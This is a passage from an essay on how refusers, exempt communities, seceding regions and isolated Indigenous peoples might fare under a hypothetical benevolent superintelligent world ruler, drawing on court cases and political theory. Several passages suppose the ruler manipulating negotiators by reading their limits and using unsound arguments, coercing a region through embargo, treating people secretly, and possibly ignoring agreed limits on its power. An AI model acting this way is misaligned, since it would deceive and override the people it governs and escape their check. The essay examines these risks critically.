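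The Amish qualify for exemption partly because there are few of them, which may change. North America had about 411,000 Amish in 2025, up from about 178,000 in 2000, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies Anabaptist groups. At that rate their population doubles roughly every 21 years, and a valley of 4,000 would have more than 100,000 people after a century. A ruler that needs no taxes or soldiers could keep exempting a group that size, but a government that needs them might withdraw an exemption it granted when the group was small.

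### How secure the exemptions are

The Court narrowed the constitutional right in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). Oregon had denied unemployment benefits to two men who lost their jobs for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in a Native American Church ceremony. The Court ruled that people must obey a neutral law that applies to everyone, even if it forbids something their religion requires. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, admitted that small religions would do worse than large ones when asking legislatures for exemptions. He called this an "unavoidable consequence of democratic government" and preferred it to letting each person's conscience be a law unto itself.

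Congress responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act in 1993. Under the act, government may seriously burden someone's religion only if it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means. The Court ruled in 1997 that Congress could not impose this test on the states. Many states have passed similar laws, but legislatures can repeal such laws as easily as they passed them. The Court has also left *Smith* in place. In April 2026, it agreed to hear a case about how its rule applies but declined to consider overruling it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

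The Court left *Yoder* in place in *Smith* and strengthened it in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). A school board in Maryland had refused to let parents take their young children out of lessons that used storybooks with LGBTQ themes. The Court sided with the parents, holding that government needs a very strong justification for a law that substantially interferes with a child's religious development, as Wisconsin's did, even if the law is neutral and applies to everyone.

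Amish families in New York have tried to bring vaccination under that rule. The state's legislature ended the religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019 after a severe measles outbreak, by votes of 84 to 61 and 36 to 26 in its two chambers. The state later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated children. The parents could have avoided the requirement by homeschooling, but they believe learning in a group is vital to a child's spiritual development.

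The parents lost in the federal appeals court in March 2025. In December, the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the lower court to reconsider it in light of *Mahmoud* (SCOTUSblog, *Miller v. McDonald*). Rothschild's *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR as Doctrinal Signal* (2026) notes that the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate that lacked religious exemptions.

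The Second Circuit appeals court nevertheless reached the same result in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). The judges reasoned that New York's vaccination law does not regulate what children learn, make them affirm a belief or expose them to teaching that contradicts their parents' faith. The parents argued that vaccination is a greater burden than a storybook, because they can counter a book's message at home but can't undo an injection. The judges replied that the rule depends on the kind of burden rather than its size, just as a heavy fine differs in kind from a short jail term. They also rejected the argument that the Amish are too few and too isolated to matter, because nearly all the pupils in these schools are unvaccinated and such clusters had most worried the legislature.

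The distinction between kinds of burden is hard to justify to someone who believes the injection is a sin. But it shows that *Yoder* now protects a community's power to shape its children's beliefs. If American courts applied the same distinction to the valley, they might stop the ruler from taking over its school but not from regulating its clinic.

The Amish have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again, as Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026) reports. The justices will probably decide whether to hear it in the coming weeks, according to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption to Maine vaccine* (2026), which relays USA Today. On December 3, 2026, the Court refused an emergency request from a Maine father whose son can't enroll in public school because he is not fully vaccinated. Two of the nine justices would have granted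 it. The order doesn't decide the Amish case, but it suggests that most of the justices see no urgent need to require exemptions from vaccination.

In Maine, 71% of voters approved ending the religious exemption from vaccine requirements, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026). Exemptions that depend on legislation last only while the majority is willing to keep them, and a majority that would install a permanent ruler might not be willing. The Amish families in New York can at least move, since all but five states allow religious exemptions from school vaccination, as Inquisitr notes. Their lawyers say in Amish America's *Lawyers Say Amish Will Leave New York If They Lose School Vaccine* that the families intend to leave if they lose their case, but a worldwide ruler's rules would apply wherever they went.

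The reasoning behind *Smith* applies poorly to a superintelligent ruler. Scalia warned that a government that had to justify every burden on religion would be "courting anarchy", because judges would face endless claims for exemption from every kind of law, but a superintelligent ruler could consider each claim. If officials may grant exceptions to a law case by case, American courts also stop treating it as general and require a strong reason for refusing a religious exception. A ruler that sets a separate quarantine for each household or a separate tax for each business constantly makes exceptions, so it could hardly tell the valley that its rules have to be the same for everyone.

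### A licence without a photograph

Some systems are supposed to work only if they include everybody. The Hutterites, a religious group related to the Amish, live in farming colonies and own property in common. Members of the Wilson Colony in Alberta believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to be photographed. For 29 years the province gave religious objectors driving licences without photographs. In 2003 it began requiring a photograph from every driver so that facial-recognition software could check that nobody held two licences. Alberta offered to leave the picture off the colony's licences if it could keep the picture in its database. The colony offered to carry licences marked as invalid for identification. Neither side accepted, because the province wanted the photographs and the colony objected to being photographed at all.

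The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the province by four votes to three in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin reasoned that any exemption would leave a gap that identity thieves might exploit, and that no lesser measure would protect the system as well. She accepted that the rule burdened the colony, but reasoned that driving is not a right and that the colony could hire outsiders to take its goods to market and its members to the doctor.

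Justice Rosalie Abella answered in dissent that the system already had a much larger gap. More than 700,000 people in Alberta had no driving licence, so their faces were not in the database either. Exempting about 250 Hutterites would have increased the number of missing faces by less than 0.04%. The province also had no evidence that the old exemption had ever helped a thief. A colony that had to hire drivers would lose part of the self-sufficiency its religion required.

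Abella had the better argument about the numbers. A fair comparison would have measured how much security the system lost without the missing photographs, but the majority compared a system that included every driver with one that did not. Someone defending a universal rule under a superintelligent ruler should have to make the same calculation. Suppose the ruler keeps a register of everyone's fingerprints to identify bodies after a disaster, and the valley declines to take part. If the ruler can identify 99.9% of bodies with the full register and 99.8% without the valley's prints, the exemption leaves only one more body in a thousand unidentified, and nearly all of those bodies would be the valley's own people.

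More capable technology could remove the practical conflict. A ruler that recognized people by their voice or walk would not need anyone to pose for a photograph. This might satisfy the Hutterites, who objected to taking part in making an image. But refusers who object to being watched would be worse off, because they could no longer avoid it by staying away from the licensing office.

### Refusers without a religion

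Burger insisted that *Yoder* protects only religion. He wrote that if the Amish had rejected modern life as Henry David Thoreau did when he went to live alone at Walden Pond, their choice would have been "philosophical and personal" and the Constitution would not have covered it. Section 1402(g) also requires membership in a religious sect. The valley would fail both tests if its members held only a secular belief that people should govern themselves.

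In *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2013), Brian Leiter finds no good moral reason for the law to favour religious conscience over other kinds. He compares a Sikh boy who must carry a ceremonial dagger with a farm boy who carries a knife passed from father to son for generations. Giving up the knife might hurt both boys equally, yet in many countries only the Sikh boy has a legal claim to bring his to school. Leiter thinks a state should generally refuse exemptions that shift burdens onto other people, so he doesn't conclude that both boys should win. If a rule can work without the objector's obedience, an exemption can easily avoid shifting burdens, and secular objectors should have the same exemption as religious ones.

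In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry suggests another way to treat them equally. He argues that reasons strong enough to justify a rule usually justify applying it to everyone, and that a government without such reasons should drop the rule instead of excusing selected groups. On this view, a ruler that could let the valley skip its weekly reports should ask whether anyone needs to file them. Barry's approach would free many refusers without examining their beliefs, but it would not help a group that wants to be exempt from something others need, such as a common court.

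A practical argument for favouring religious groups is that they seem to last longer. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century and found that the religious ones were much more likely than the secular ones to survive in any given year. If that pattern holds, a secular valley would be more likely to break up and leave old people without the care they had counted on, so the ruler would have a reason to keep a place open for them outside the valley. The greater risk of failure does not show that secular groups have a weaker claim to try. The pattern also may not apply to a community of refusers, since secular communes of that era often had ambitious economic plans that such a community might not share.

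### The right to leave

A community exempt from the ruler's authority still governs its own members. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) that outsiders should let communities live by their own customs, including illiberal ones, provided that members are free to leave. He regards communities as associations of individuals, with no rights of their own. Their authority, in his view, comes from their members' continued willingness to live under it. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he adds that people who would lose a lot by leaving face a harder choice but are still free.

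Refusers could easily adopt this theory, because it makes continued acceptance the basis of authority. But it would commit them to letting others leave the valley as readily as they want to leave the ruler. Kukathas also requires a wider society willing to take in those who leave, and under a worldwide ruler that society consists of the ruler's subjects. Someone who can't bear the valley's customs but also thinks it wrong for a machine to rule people could leave the valley only by living under the ruler.

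Leslie Green replies in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994) that most people are born into their religion or culture rather than choosing to join it. Leaving is risky and disorienting, so being able to leave doesn't show that a member stays willingly. He concludes that members need rights inside the group as well as a way out, and warns that a society that ignores them may become a "mosaic of tyrannies". The argument should be familiar to a refuser, since residents who can't realistically emigrate do not accept a state by staying in it. The same reasoning applies to a member of the valley who can't realistically leave.

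Susan Moller Okin's *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) examines women's ability to leave their communities. In many traditional communities, girls receive less education than boys, marry younger and grow up expecting to serve others. Women may therefore have the most reason to leave but be the least able to. A woman who leaves may lose her children and a culture she loves, although she objected only to how it treated her. Okin's argument applies less directly to Amish schooling, since boys and girls both stop after eighth grade, but it would apply strongly to a holdout community that married girls off at 16.

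Barry distinguishes three kinds of loss that people can suffer when they leave a community. Some are intrinsic to leaving, as when a former Catholic can't receive communion. Others arise because people are free to choose their company, and no government should force a mother to eat with a son who has left her church. The rest, such as losing a livelihood, are ones a community has no right to impose. A government may prevent these or make the community pay compensation. Canada's Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). A Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled members who converted to another church. They asked for a share of the property they had helped to build, and the Court ruled that they were entitled to nothing.

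Exemptions can also make leaving the community harder. An Amish woman who leaves at 58, after a working life exempt from Social Security, has earned no pension. She generally needs ten years of covered work to qualify, so she would be about 68 before she had one of her own. Her waiver was part of a fair bargain while her church supported her, but she loses that support when she leaves.

A rich and benevolent ruler could remove nearly all of these material costs by giving every leaver a home, an income and an education, whatever her age and whatever the community had kept from her. Leaving would still be painful for baptized Amish adults, because their church expels them and their relatives may refuse to eat at the same table. People who leave before baptism, which the Amish normally choose in their late teens or early twenties, do not face this formal shunning. Okin's and Green's objections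 would therefore lose some force, especially for young people who left before baptism, but they would still apply to a mother of six.

The Young Center reports that about 85% or more of Amish children eventually join the church, but this doesn't show how free they are to leave. Kukathas could take it as a sign that they like the life, and Okin could say that people with eight years of schooling and no friends outside have few alternatives. Stricter Amish groups tend to keep more of their children than relaxed ones, which fits either explanation. A better test would be to make leaving much easier and see whether the rate changed. If the ruler funded a generous welcome for leavers at the edge of the valley and retention fell from 85% to 80%, most of those who stayed probably wanted to. A fall to 30% would suggest that poverty and ignorance had been keeping people in, although some of the young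 might just have been drawn by the ruler's wealth.

### Children who never refused

Kukathas leaves parents and communities with wide power over children, partly because he thinks a state strong enough to correct every bad parent is strong enough to do great harm, and may be wrong about what counts as bad parenting. This reason is much weaker if the ruler is competent and benevolent. His other reason, that people disagree about how to live and no authority should settle this for everyone, is unaffected.

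The valley's parents say that the voters could not accept the ruler on their behalf. By the same reasoning, the parents can't refuse it on behalf of their children. A girl born in the valley has consented neither to the ruler nor to the valley's council. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust, so that she can use them when she grows up. On this view, her parents may raise her in their own way of life, but they may not make her unable to choose another.

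How much schooling a child needs to keep her future open depends partly on whether she can catch up later. Justice Byron White agreed with the result in *Yoder*, but noted that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers and would need formal training. Wisconsin had a reason to require school until 16, because an adult with a job and children may never get another chance. A ruler that could teach chemistry to anyone at 25 would have less reason to require it at 15, so its minimum could be lower than Wisconsin's. A child would still need to read well, know that other ways of living exist, and know that she may leave and will have help if she does. The ruler would also owe her protection from death and serious injury, since a child who dies at nine of a curable infection cannot catch up later.

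The valley's residents may object that a ruler that guarantees all this has not left them alone. Suppose Leah is 16 and wants to leave, and the ruler is considering three arrangements. It could keep a house just outside the valley where anyone may ask for help. It could have someone speak privately with each 16-year-old once a year. Or it could set the school's curriculum and inspect the lessons.

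The house intrudes least, but it is useless to Leah if nobody has told her about it or if her parents lock her in. Inspecting every lesson would give the ruler control of the school, which is much of what the valley refused to give it. A yearly conversation with a visitor is probably enough in most cases. The visitor need not represent the ruler and could be a human from another holdout community, chosen with the valley's help. The valley would lose some privacy but keep its courts, its clinic and most of what it teaches.

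Guaranteeing that Leah can leave would therefore limit the exemption without ending it or requiring the valley to accept the ruler's general authority. If her parents locked her in, anyone who could safely let her out, including the ruler, would have a good reason to do so. But a ruler with final authority also decides what counts as locking her in. It might at first count only locked doors, and later count a sermon that frightens her or a festival that makes her sad to go. A fixed list of grounds for intervening, agreed before the exemption begins, would give the valley something definite to cite, though it could not force the ruler to keep to the list.

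Leah would also need somewhere to go if she rejected the ruler as firmly as her parents do. If only one valley were exempt, she would have to choose between its customs and the ruler's authority. Several exempt communities with different customs, each willing to take in people from the others, would let her leave home without accepting that authority.

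## Leaving with territory: secession and peoples who avoid contact

An exempt valley still lives under a ruler that claims the right to govern it. A region could go further and seek to secede, taking its people and land out of the ruler's authority and forming its own state. Suppose Arden, a mountain region with 100,000 voters, votes against the ruler in the worldwide referendum and later votes by 60% to 40% to leave. If it succeeds, it will be independent of the ruler, roughly as Norway has been independent of Sweden since 1905.

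The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* distinguishes a permission to secede from a claim-right, which also obliges others not to interfere. A runner, for example, has a permission to try to win a race, but the other runners don't have to let her. Arden needs a claim-right, because if it had only a permission, the ruler would be equally free to stop it and would always succeed. Philosophers disagree about who has a claim-right to secede.

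### Secession as a cure for injustice

Allen Buchanan holds that a group may secede without its state's agreement only as a last resort against serious injustice, much as a people may revolt against a tyrant. He names three injustices that can justify secession: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent violation of agreements that gave a minority self-government. This view, called the remedial theory, explains how a state can lose its claim to land, since on this view the claim depends on the state providing justice there. The theory also gives governments a reason to behave well.

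Arden may have a case for secession even if the ruler is competent and benevolent, massacres nobody and keeps its agreements. Annexation is an injustice in how a government acquired a territory, and governing the territory well afterwards does not undo it. The Baltic republics could leave the Soviet Union in 1991 on the ground that it had wrongly taken them, and that ground would have been just as good if Moscow had governed them kindly. If Arden was an independent country that never agreed to abide by the worldwide count, the ruler would have wronged it in a similar way, though without an invasion, by taking control of it without its consent.

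Arden's case is weaker if it was a province of a country that voted yes, because its own state handed it over and no foreign power seized it. Buchanan's list doesn't include such transfers, though most people would object if France gave Brittany to a better-run neighbour against the Bretons' will.

Arden could also argue that a permanent ruler violates the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that everyone may take part in government and that elections must be periodic. But under stricter remedial theories, only violations such as mass killing justify secession. Remedial theorists also assume that a sufficiently just state has authority over everyone in its territory, which a refuser denies. Arden's case therefore depends on whether the ruler counts as just without elections, which can't be settled by remedial theory alone.

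Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a remedial right*, agrees with Buchanan that nations may secede unilaterally only to remedy an injustice, but holds that they also have a primary right to self-determination, one that doesn't depend on an earlier wrong. If so, a ruler that ended a nation's self-government would arguably commit the injustice that justifies secession. Buchanan has considered adding a fourth injustice to his list, a state's refusal to negotiate about autonomy with a group that has a reasonable claim to it. A benevolent ruler could easily avoid that injustice by offering Arden the kind of exemption the valley has.

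### Secession by choice

Other philosophers think a group can have a right to secede without having suffered any injustice. In *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984), Harry Beran argues that a liberal society should be as voluntary as possible, so it should let a territorial group leave if the group wants to and separation is feasible. Daniel Philpott's *In Defense of Self-Determination* (1995) derives the right from individual autonomy, the same value that supports democracy, and requires the new state to protect its own minorities.

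Christopher Wellman, who also defended the samaritan argument for obeying the state, sets these conditions:

- A majority in the territory votes to secede.
- The group is willing and able to run a state that performs the functions that justify having one, such as protecting basic rights and keeping order.
- The state it leaves can still perform those functions too.

Wellman defends the last two conditions by arguing that a state may control territory only because it needs the territory to do its job. If a region can do that job for itself and the rest of the state can manage without it, the state loses its reason for keeping the region.

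This reasoning is hard for a superintelligent ruler to use. An ordinary state might collapse after losing its only port or a third of its taxpayers, but the ruler could protect everyone else without Arden. Its claim to keep any particular place weakens as it becomes more capable, because it needs that place less.

Whether Arden could function as a state depends on the standard it has to meet. Suppose its people lived to 81 on average under human government and would live to 110 under the ruler. If a state has to match the ruler, no human government in history would have qualified. Wellman requires only that a state perform its functions adequately, and Arden's old government did. Arden would still have to show that it could contain an epidemic and that nobody would build dangerous weapons or a rival AI there, which is a separate and harder problem.

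The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the right theory depends on how dangerous a secession is. Norway left Sweden peacefully, and it would have been unreasonable to demand that Norwegians first prove they were victims. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia set off a war, and where war is likely, only grave injustice seems enough to justify leaving. A ruler that can keep the peace could make the risk of war in nearly every secession as low as it was in Norway's. That favours the choice theory, although the ruler could also make a secession dangerous by resisting it.

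### The forty percent who want to stay

Arden votes to leave, but 40,000 of its voters want to keep the ruler. Many of them live in Lowmere, a district of 20,000 voters that votes 70% to 30% to stay. The rest of Arden has 54,000 voters who want to leave and 26,000 who want to stay.

| Arrangement | Voters who get the government they rejected |
|---|---|
| All of Arden stays | 60,000 |
| All of Arden leaves | 40,000 |
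| Arden leaves and Lowmere stays | 26,000 outside Lowmere and 6,000 in it, or 32,000 |
| The same, but a village in Lowmere leaves with Arden | 30,800 |

The village in the last row has 2,000 voters, of whom 1,600 want to leave. Dividing a territory and letting the majority in each part decide can never increase the number of disappointed voters. A majority vote disappoints only the smaller camp, whether its members want to leave or stay, and the smaller camps in the parts can't add up to more than the smaller camp in the whole. If the division continued down to single households, almost nobody would be disappointed, but each household would be in the position of Nozick's independent, with too little territory for a hospital.

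Critics fear that a right to secede would break states into ever smaller pieces in this way. Wellman replies that small groups usually can't run a state, so his conditions stop the process early. Under a superintelligent ruler, those conditions limit only the groups that want to leave its rule. A single house in Arden could hardly govern itself, but it could probably remain under the ruler, which can deliver medicine and settle disputes anywhere. Beran requires seceders to allow their own subgroups to leave where that is feasible, so Arden could not reasonably refuse to let Lowmere stay with the ruler.

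Lister argues that every approach to secession must deal with dissenters inside the new borders, and that some leading theories would make population transfers almost inevitable in practice, even though their defenders reject such transfers. People on the losing side may move because they feel unsafe or unwelcome, or their neighbours may drive them out. The ruler could make moving much less painful by building an equally good house elsewhere, but it could not replace a family farm or a churchyard. It could also keep treating the 26,000 who stayed in Arden and judging disputes among them. Arden would then be giving its dissenters the kind of exemption that refusers want from the ruler.

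Counting disappointed voters also treats two different losses as equal. A supporter of the ruler who ends up in independent Arden can move almost anywhere else on Earth and still live under the ruler, but until Arden leaves, a refuser has nowhere to live outside the ruler's authority. The first region to secede would therefore help refusers everywhere, including the 6,000 in Lowmere, if it would admit them.

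### Rich regions and threats to leave

A rich region might secede to avoid sharing its wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Catalonia, whose departure might leave Spain unable to pay for its welfare state. Wellman answers that inequality can justify conditions on secession but not a ban, just as a court can let a rich husband divorce but make him support his wife. Critics reply that courts can enforce a divorce settlement, but no authority could make an independent Catalonia keep paying.

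The ruler could make Arden pay for leaving, but it would be judging a dispute to which it was a party. Suppose Arden has a mine that supplies a third of a metal used in medical equipment. The ruler could fairly require Arden to sell the metal at a reasonable price while people elsewhere needed it, but not after finding a substitute. If the ruler has made everyone else rich, Arden is more likely to need their support than to owe them any.

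The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues against putting a right to secede in a constitution because minorities would use the threat of leaving to get their way on unrelated matters, instead of trying to persuade their fellow citizens. Buchanan replies that a constitution can make leaving possible but slow. Ethiopia's constitution, for example, requires two large majorities and a waiting period.

Sunstein's objection assumes a democracy that threats to secede could damage. Under a ruler with final authority, citizens no longer settle questions by persuading one another and voting, so a threat to leave may be the only influence a region has. The threat would be weak, since the ruler can manage without the region, but a benevolent ruler might still take it as useful evidence that its rule was making people unhappy.

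Buchanan also notes that people who are unsure how a union will work may be more willing to join if its constitution lets them leave. The organizers of the referendum could therefore write a right to secede into the ruler's mandate, perhaps requiring two votes of at least 60%, three years apart. This right would also benefit any yes voters who came to regret their choice. However, a ruler with final authority might not honour the clause.

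### Quebec and the duty to negotiate

In 1995, voters in Quebec rejected a proposal for sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. The Canadian government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could secede on its own. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court ruled that it could not, under either Canadian or international law. Secession would change the constitution, which requires negotiation with the rest of Canada. But if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave on a clear question, the other governments would have a duty to negotiate.

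The judges held that Quebec could not dictate its departure and discuss only the details, because "that would not be a negotiation at all". Canada could not ignore the vote either, because that would treat Quebecers' wishes as worthless. Neither of the "two legitimate majorities", one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole, could simply overrule the other. The negotiators would have to consider the national debt, boundaries, and the rights of minorities, including Indigenous peoples in Quebec. The judges accepted that even honest talks might fail, and declined to say what would happen then.

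A worldwide referendum would produce two majorities of the same kind, one for the ruler and one in Arden against it. Arden's case for leaving is in some ways stronger than Quebec's. The judges in Quebec's case relied on 131 years of shared institutions, but Arden would have no history of shared institutions with the ruler on the day after the referendum. After forty years under the ruler, Arden's economy and hospitals might be very hard to separate from everyone else's, so talks would be simpler if they started early.

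The judges' account of international law may help Arden as well. They held that a people may secede if it is a colony or lives under foreign domination, and possibly if its state denies it any meaningful self-determination. Quebecers had full access to government, so none of these conditions applied to them. Nobody under the ruler would have such access. A defender of the ruler could reply that it treats Arden like everywhere else, but equal treatment doesn't show that people have any say in how they are governed.

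Canada's way of enforcing the duty would be harder to copy. The Supreme Court of Canada left it to politicians to decide whether a majority and a question were clear, and said that judges would not supervise the talks. The Government of Canada's *Draft Bill to give effect to the requirement for clarity*, which became law in 2000, gives the federal House of Commons a role in deciding both. The equivalent here would be letting the ruler decide whether Arden had really voted to leave. The main penalty for negotiating in bad faith was that other countries might favour the other side when deciding whether to recognise Quebec, and under a worldwide ruler there would be no other countries to do this.

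Negotiation also assumes that neither side can tell exactly what the other would accept. Suppose Arden's delegates would accept any deal worth at least 20 on some scale, and the ruler would go as high as 80. Two human teams with these limits, each unaware of the other's, might settle near 50. A ruler that could infer the delegates' limit from their faces and messages could offer 21 and know they would take it. It might also find arguments that persuaded them whether or not the arguments were sound.

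A benevolent ruler might offer 50 anyway, but then Arden's terms would depend on the ruler's generosity rather than on bargaining. Rules could reduce the imbalance by requiring the ruler to publish its best offer first, put everything in writing, and give Arden's voters a year to debate the offer before a second vote. The most useful rule would have Arden leave on standard terms if the talks fail, because the ruler could then gain nothing by outlasting or outwitting the delegates. But only the ruler would have the power to enforce that rule.

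### Peoples who never joined

Isolated peoples would live under a worldwide ruler without ever having heard of the referendum, whereas Rousseau's opponents of the social contract knew what they were refusing. These peoples are Indigenous groups who avoid lasting contact with outsiders, often because earlier contact brought killings or epidemics. Strictly speaking, they have not refused the ruler, because nobody has told them about it. But they have made clear that they want outsiders to keep away, and they have joined no state that could vote on their behalf.

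Estimates of how many peoples avoid contact vary widely. Survival International, which campaigns for their rights, counts at least 196 groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil, in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025). Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, has 114 groups on record and has confirmed 29, according to Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de TI Kawahiva* (2026). *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of 30 to 50 societies for the whole Amazon. Some counts include unconfirmed reports, and one people may live in several separate groups.

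The count of isolated groups matters because a government has no duties towards people it doesn't recognise, as the anthropologist Lino João de Oliveira Neves complains in *Brazil has 119 indigenous groups in isolation* (Bond, 2025). The article also reports that some of the groups live across 37 areas with no protection.

Brazil used to seek out peoples who avoid contact. In 1981, the official Sydney Possuelo led an expedition to the Arara with doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, determined not to let anyone die, but in his words, "the diseases arrived, the Indians died". Brazil stopped promoting contact in 1987, and Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador later adopted similar policies. Brazilian officials now bar outsiders from land they have recognised as an isolated people's, but recognition can be very slow. Funai, the Indigenous affairs agency, confirmed in 1999 that the Kawahiva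 of the Rio Pardo existed but began marking out their territory only in 2026.

India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, and patrols the waters around it. After the 2004 tsunami, an islander fired arrows at a coastguard helicopter. In 2018, the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed there illegally. The police arrested people who had helped him get there but did not pursue the islanders. India claims the island as its territory but in practice does not enforce even its law against murder there.

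The islanders have good reason to be wary. When the British colonized the neighbouring islands in the 1850s, the Great Andamanese numbered almost 7,000. About 50 are alive today, according to Survival International. Losses in South America were often comparable. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, mostly through measles, influenza and malaria, and on average a quarter of the population died within a year.

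### Should anyone make contact?

Robert Walker and Kim Hill, who worked on that study, argued in a 2015 editorial in *Science* that governments should make carefully planned contact with isolated peoples instead of leaving them alone. According to ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, they think loggers, miners and drug smugglers will eventually reach all of these groups, so the choice is between planned and accidental contact. They would send doctors and translators prepared to stay for at least a year.

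Their study of epidemics gives some support to this plan. In 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave food and antibiotics to a newly contacted band of 25 Ache in Paraguay, and only one died. None of the 35 people in another Ache group died after a missionary family contacted them in 1979 and stayed. But dozens of Yora in Peru died within weeks after missionaries who had looked after them for up to six months took a break. The study's statistical model also predicted a death rate of 24% for a contact in 1963 and 10% for one in 2015, which would still mean six deaths in a band of 60.

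The danger of isolation itself depends on the group. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, used satellite images to measure the gardens and villages of eight groups over 10 to 14 years. Only one group was large and clearly growing. They recommended contacting groups that were not growing, if governments could organize it well, and protecting the land better if people refused contact. In the 2023 study, Walker and other colleagues found that the largest group, in the Brazilian state of Acre, was clearing 17% more land each year. They took this as "tentative empirical support" for leaving people alone, though steel tools may explain part of the increase. Smaller groups still looked very vulnerable.

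Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* objects that contact is always fatal and that isolated peoples thrive where governments protect their land. If the record of the Ache is accurate, contact is not always fatal, and the satellite evidence shows only large groups thriving on protected land. Feather (2015), in *Isolated tribes*, makes the more convincing practical objection that oil companies and loggers want these lands and would use a policy of controlled contact for their own purposes. In a letter printed alongside Feather's, the anthropologist John Bodley adds that contact could leave these peoples among the world's poor.

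A competent and benevolent ruler could remove most of these dangers by keeping the oil companies out, making newcomers rich, and keeping a doctor available for every person for as long as necessary. This would not answer Feather's other objection, that isolated people should decide for themselves if, when and how contact happens.

Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* says Walker and Hill assume that isolated people would leap at the chance of contact once they had "full information" and realised that nobody would massacre or enslave them. The 2016 study reports that people interviewed after contact agreed that fear had kept them away, but those interviews can't include anyone who died of contact or fled from it. Survival International, which also has reasons to be selective about whom it quotes, cites an Awá man in Brazil who says that he had a good life in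 the forest and would tell his uncontacted relatives that there is nothing for them outside.

A supporter of the ruler could likewise say that any refuser would accept its rule if she knew how good it was. That may be true of many people, but predicted agreement is not consent. The ruler also cannot fully inform isolated people without making the contact they are avoiding. It could instead give them less to fear by keeping attackers away for a few generations, and then wait. In Acre, neighbouring Indigenous communities leave axes and plant gardens for the isolated group, hoping to discourage raids. Such gifts also let people take what they want without meeting the giver.

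### Guarding the border

To leave isolated peoples alone, a government has to do more than stay away. Nearly every isolated group is in danger from people who want timber, minerals or farmland, and Survival International thinks almost half could disappear within ten years. The government has to stop its own citizens from entering the group's territory, and it may also have to close an upstream mine that poisons a river the group drinks from.

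PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* cites critics who say that officials give isolated peoples little attention partly because they don't vote. Under a permanent ruler nobody would vote, so this reason for neglect would disappear. The ruler could also watch a long border far more cheaply than Funai can.

But a ruler that can keep everyone out of a territory can also watch the people inside. The satellite images in the 2016 study show details about half a metre across, enough to count gardens, and nobody asked the people who planted them for permission. A ruler could watch only for people entering, without monitoring births or quarrels inside. It would also have to let people leave, since otherwise it would be imprisoning them.

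Allies of isolated peoples have sometimes been able to appeal on their behalf to an authority above the state. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had failed to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane by allowing oil extraction and illegal logging on their land. If a worldwide ruler failed in the same way, there would be no higher court to hear the case.

Arden wants to trade, so the ruler would have to show it a different kind of restraint. Because the ruler would govern everything outside Arden, it would be Arden's only supplier of most goods and the only customer for Arden's own. It could force Arden to rejoin within a year, without sending anyone across the border, by refusing to sell it medicine or by diverting its river. Respecting the secession would mean trading with Arden on ordinary terms and giving it long notice before changing them.

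### Withholding help

Guarding a border is expensive, but it doesn't require anyone to watch a person die. Malik (2011), in *No Contact*, asks whether shielding Indigenous groups from modern life is good for them, and who should decide. Both questions become more pressing as outsiders' medicine improves.

Suppose a trespasser slips past the guards and brings measles to an isolated camp of 60 people. At the average death rate in the historical records, about 15 will die. The ruler could do nothing, or it could send doctors, which would be the contact these people have always avoided. It might also be able to spread a harmless vaccine through the air without anyone noticing.

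Secretly vaccinating the people in the camp resembles what the government did when it slipped Renzo's Anna the antidote. But Anna had refused the antidote, while the people in the camp have refused visitors and have never been offered a vaccine. The ruler would also be repairing its own failure, since its guards let the trespasser through. These are good reasons to act. The danger is that a ruler that is allowed to treat people secretly whenever it thinks best has begun to govern them, and they would have no way to find out or object.

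A snakebite is a harder case because no outsider caused it. If a child in the camp will die without an antivenom that the ruler could deliver in minutes, the samaritan duty seems to require delivering it. But the same reasoning would apply to pneumonia and difficult births, and a ruler that treated every such case would soon be running the camp's health service. Feather proposes having emergency medical help ready for when a group initiates contact. The ruler could also set up a place at the edge of the forest where anyone could leave a sick child for treatment and later take her home, though some children would still die because their parents never came.

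The ruler avoids most of this difficulty in Arden, because people there can hear an offer and answer it. The ruler could tell them what its medicine does, keep the offer open to each of them, and treat those who come. Unlike the people in the camp, an adult in Arden who dies of a disease the ruler could have cured will have known about the cure and turned it down.

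## What exempt enclaves could do to everyone else

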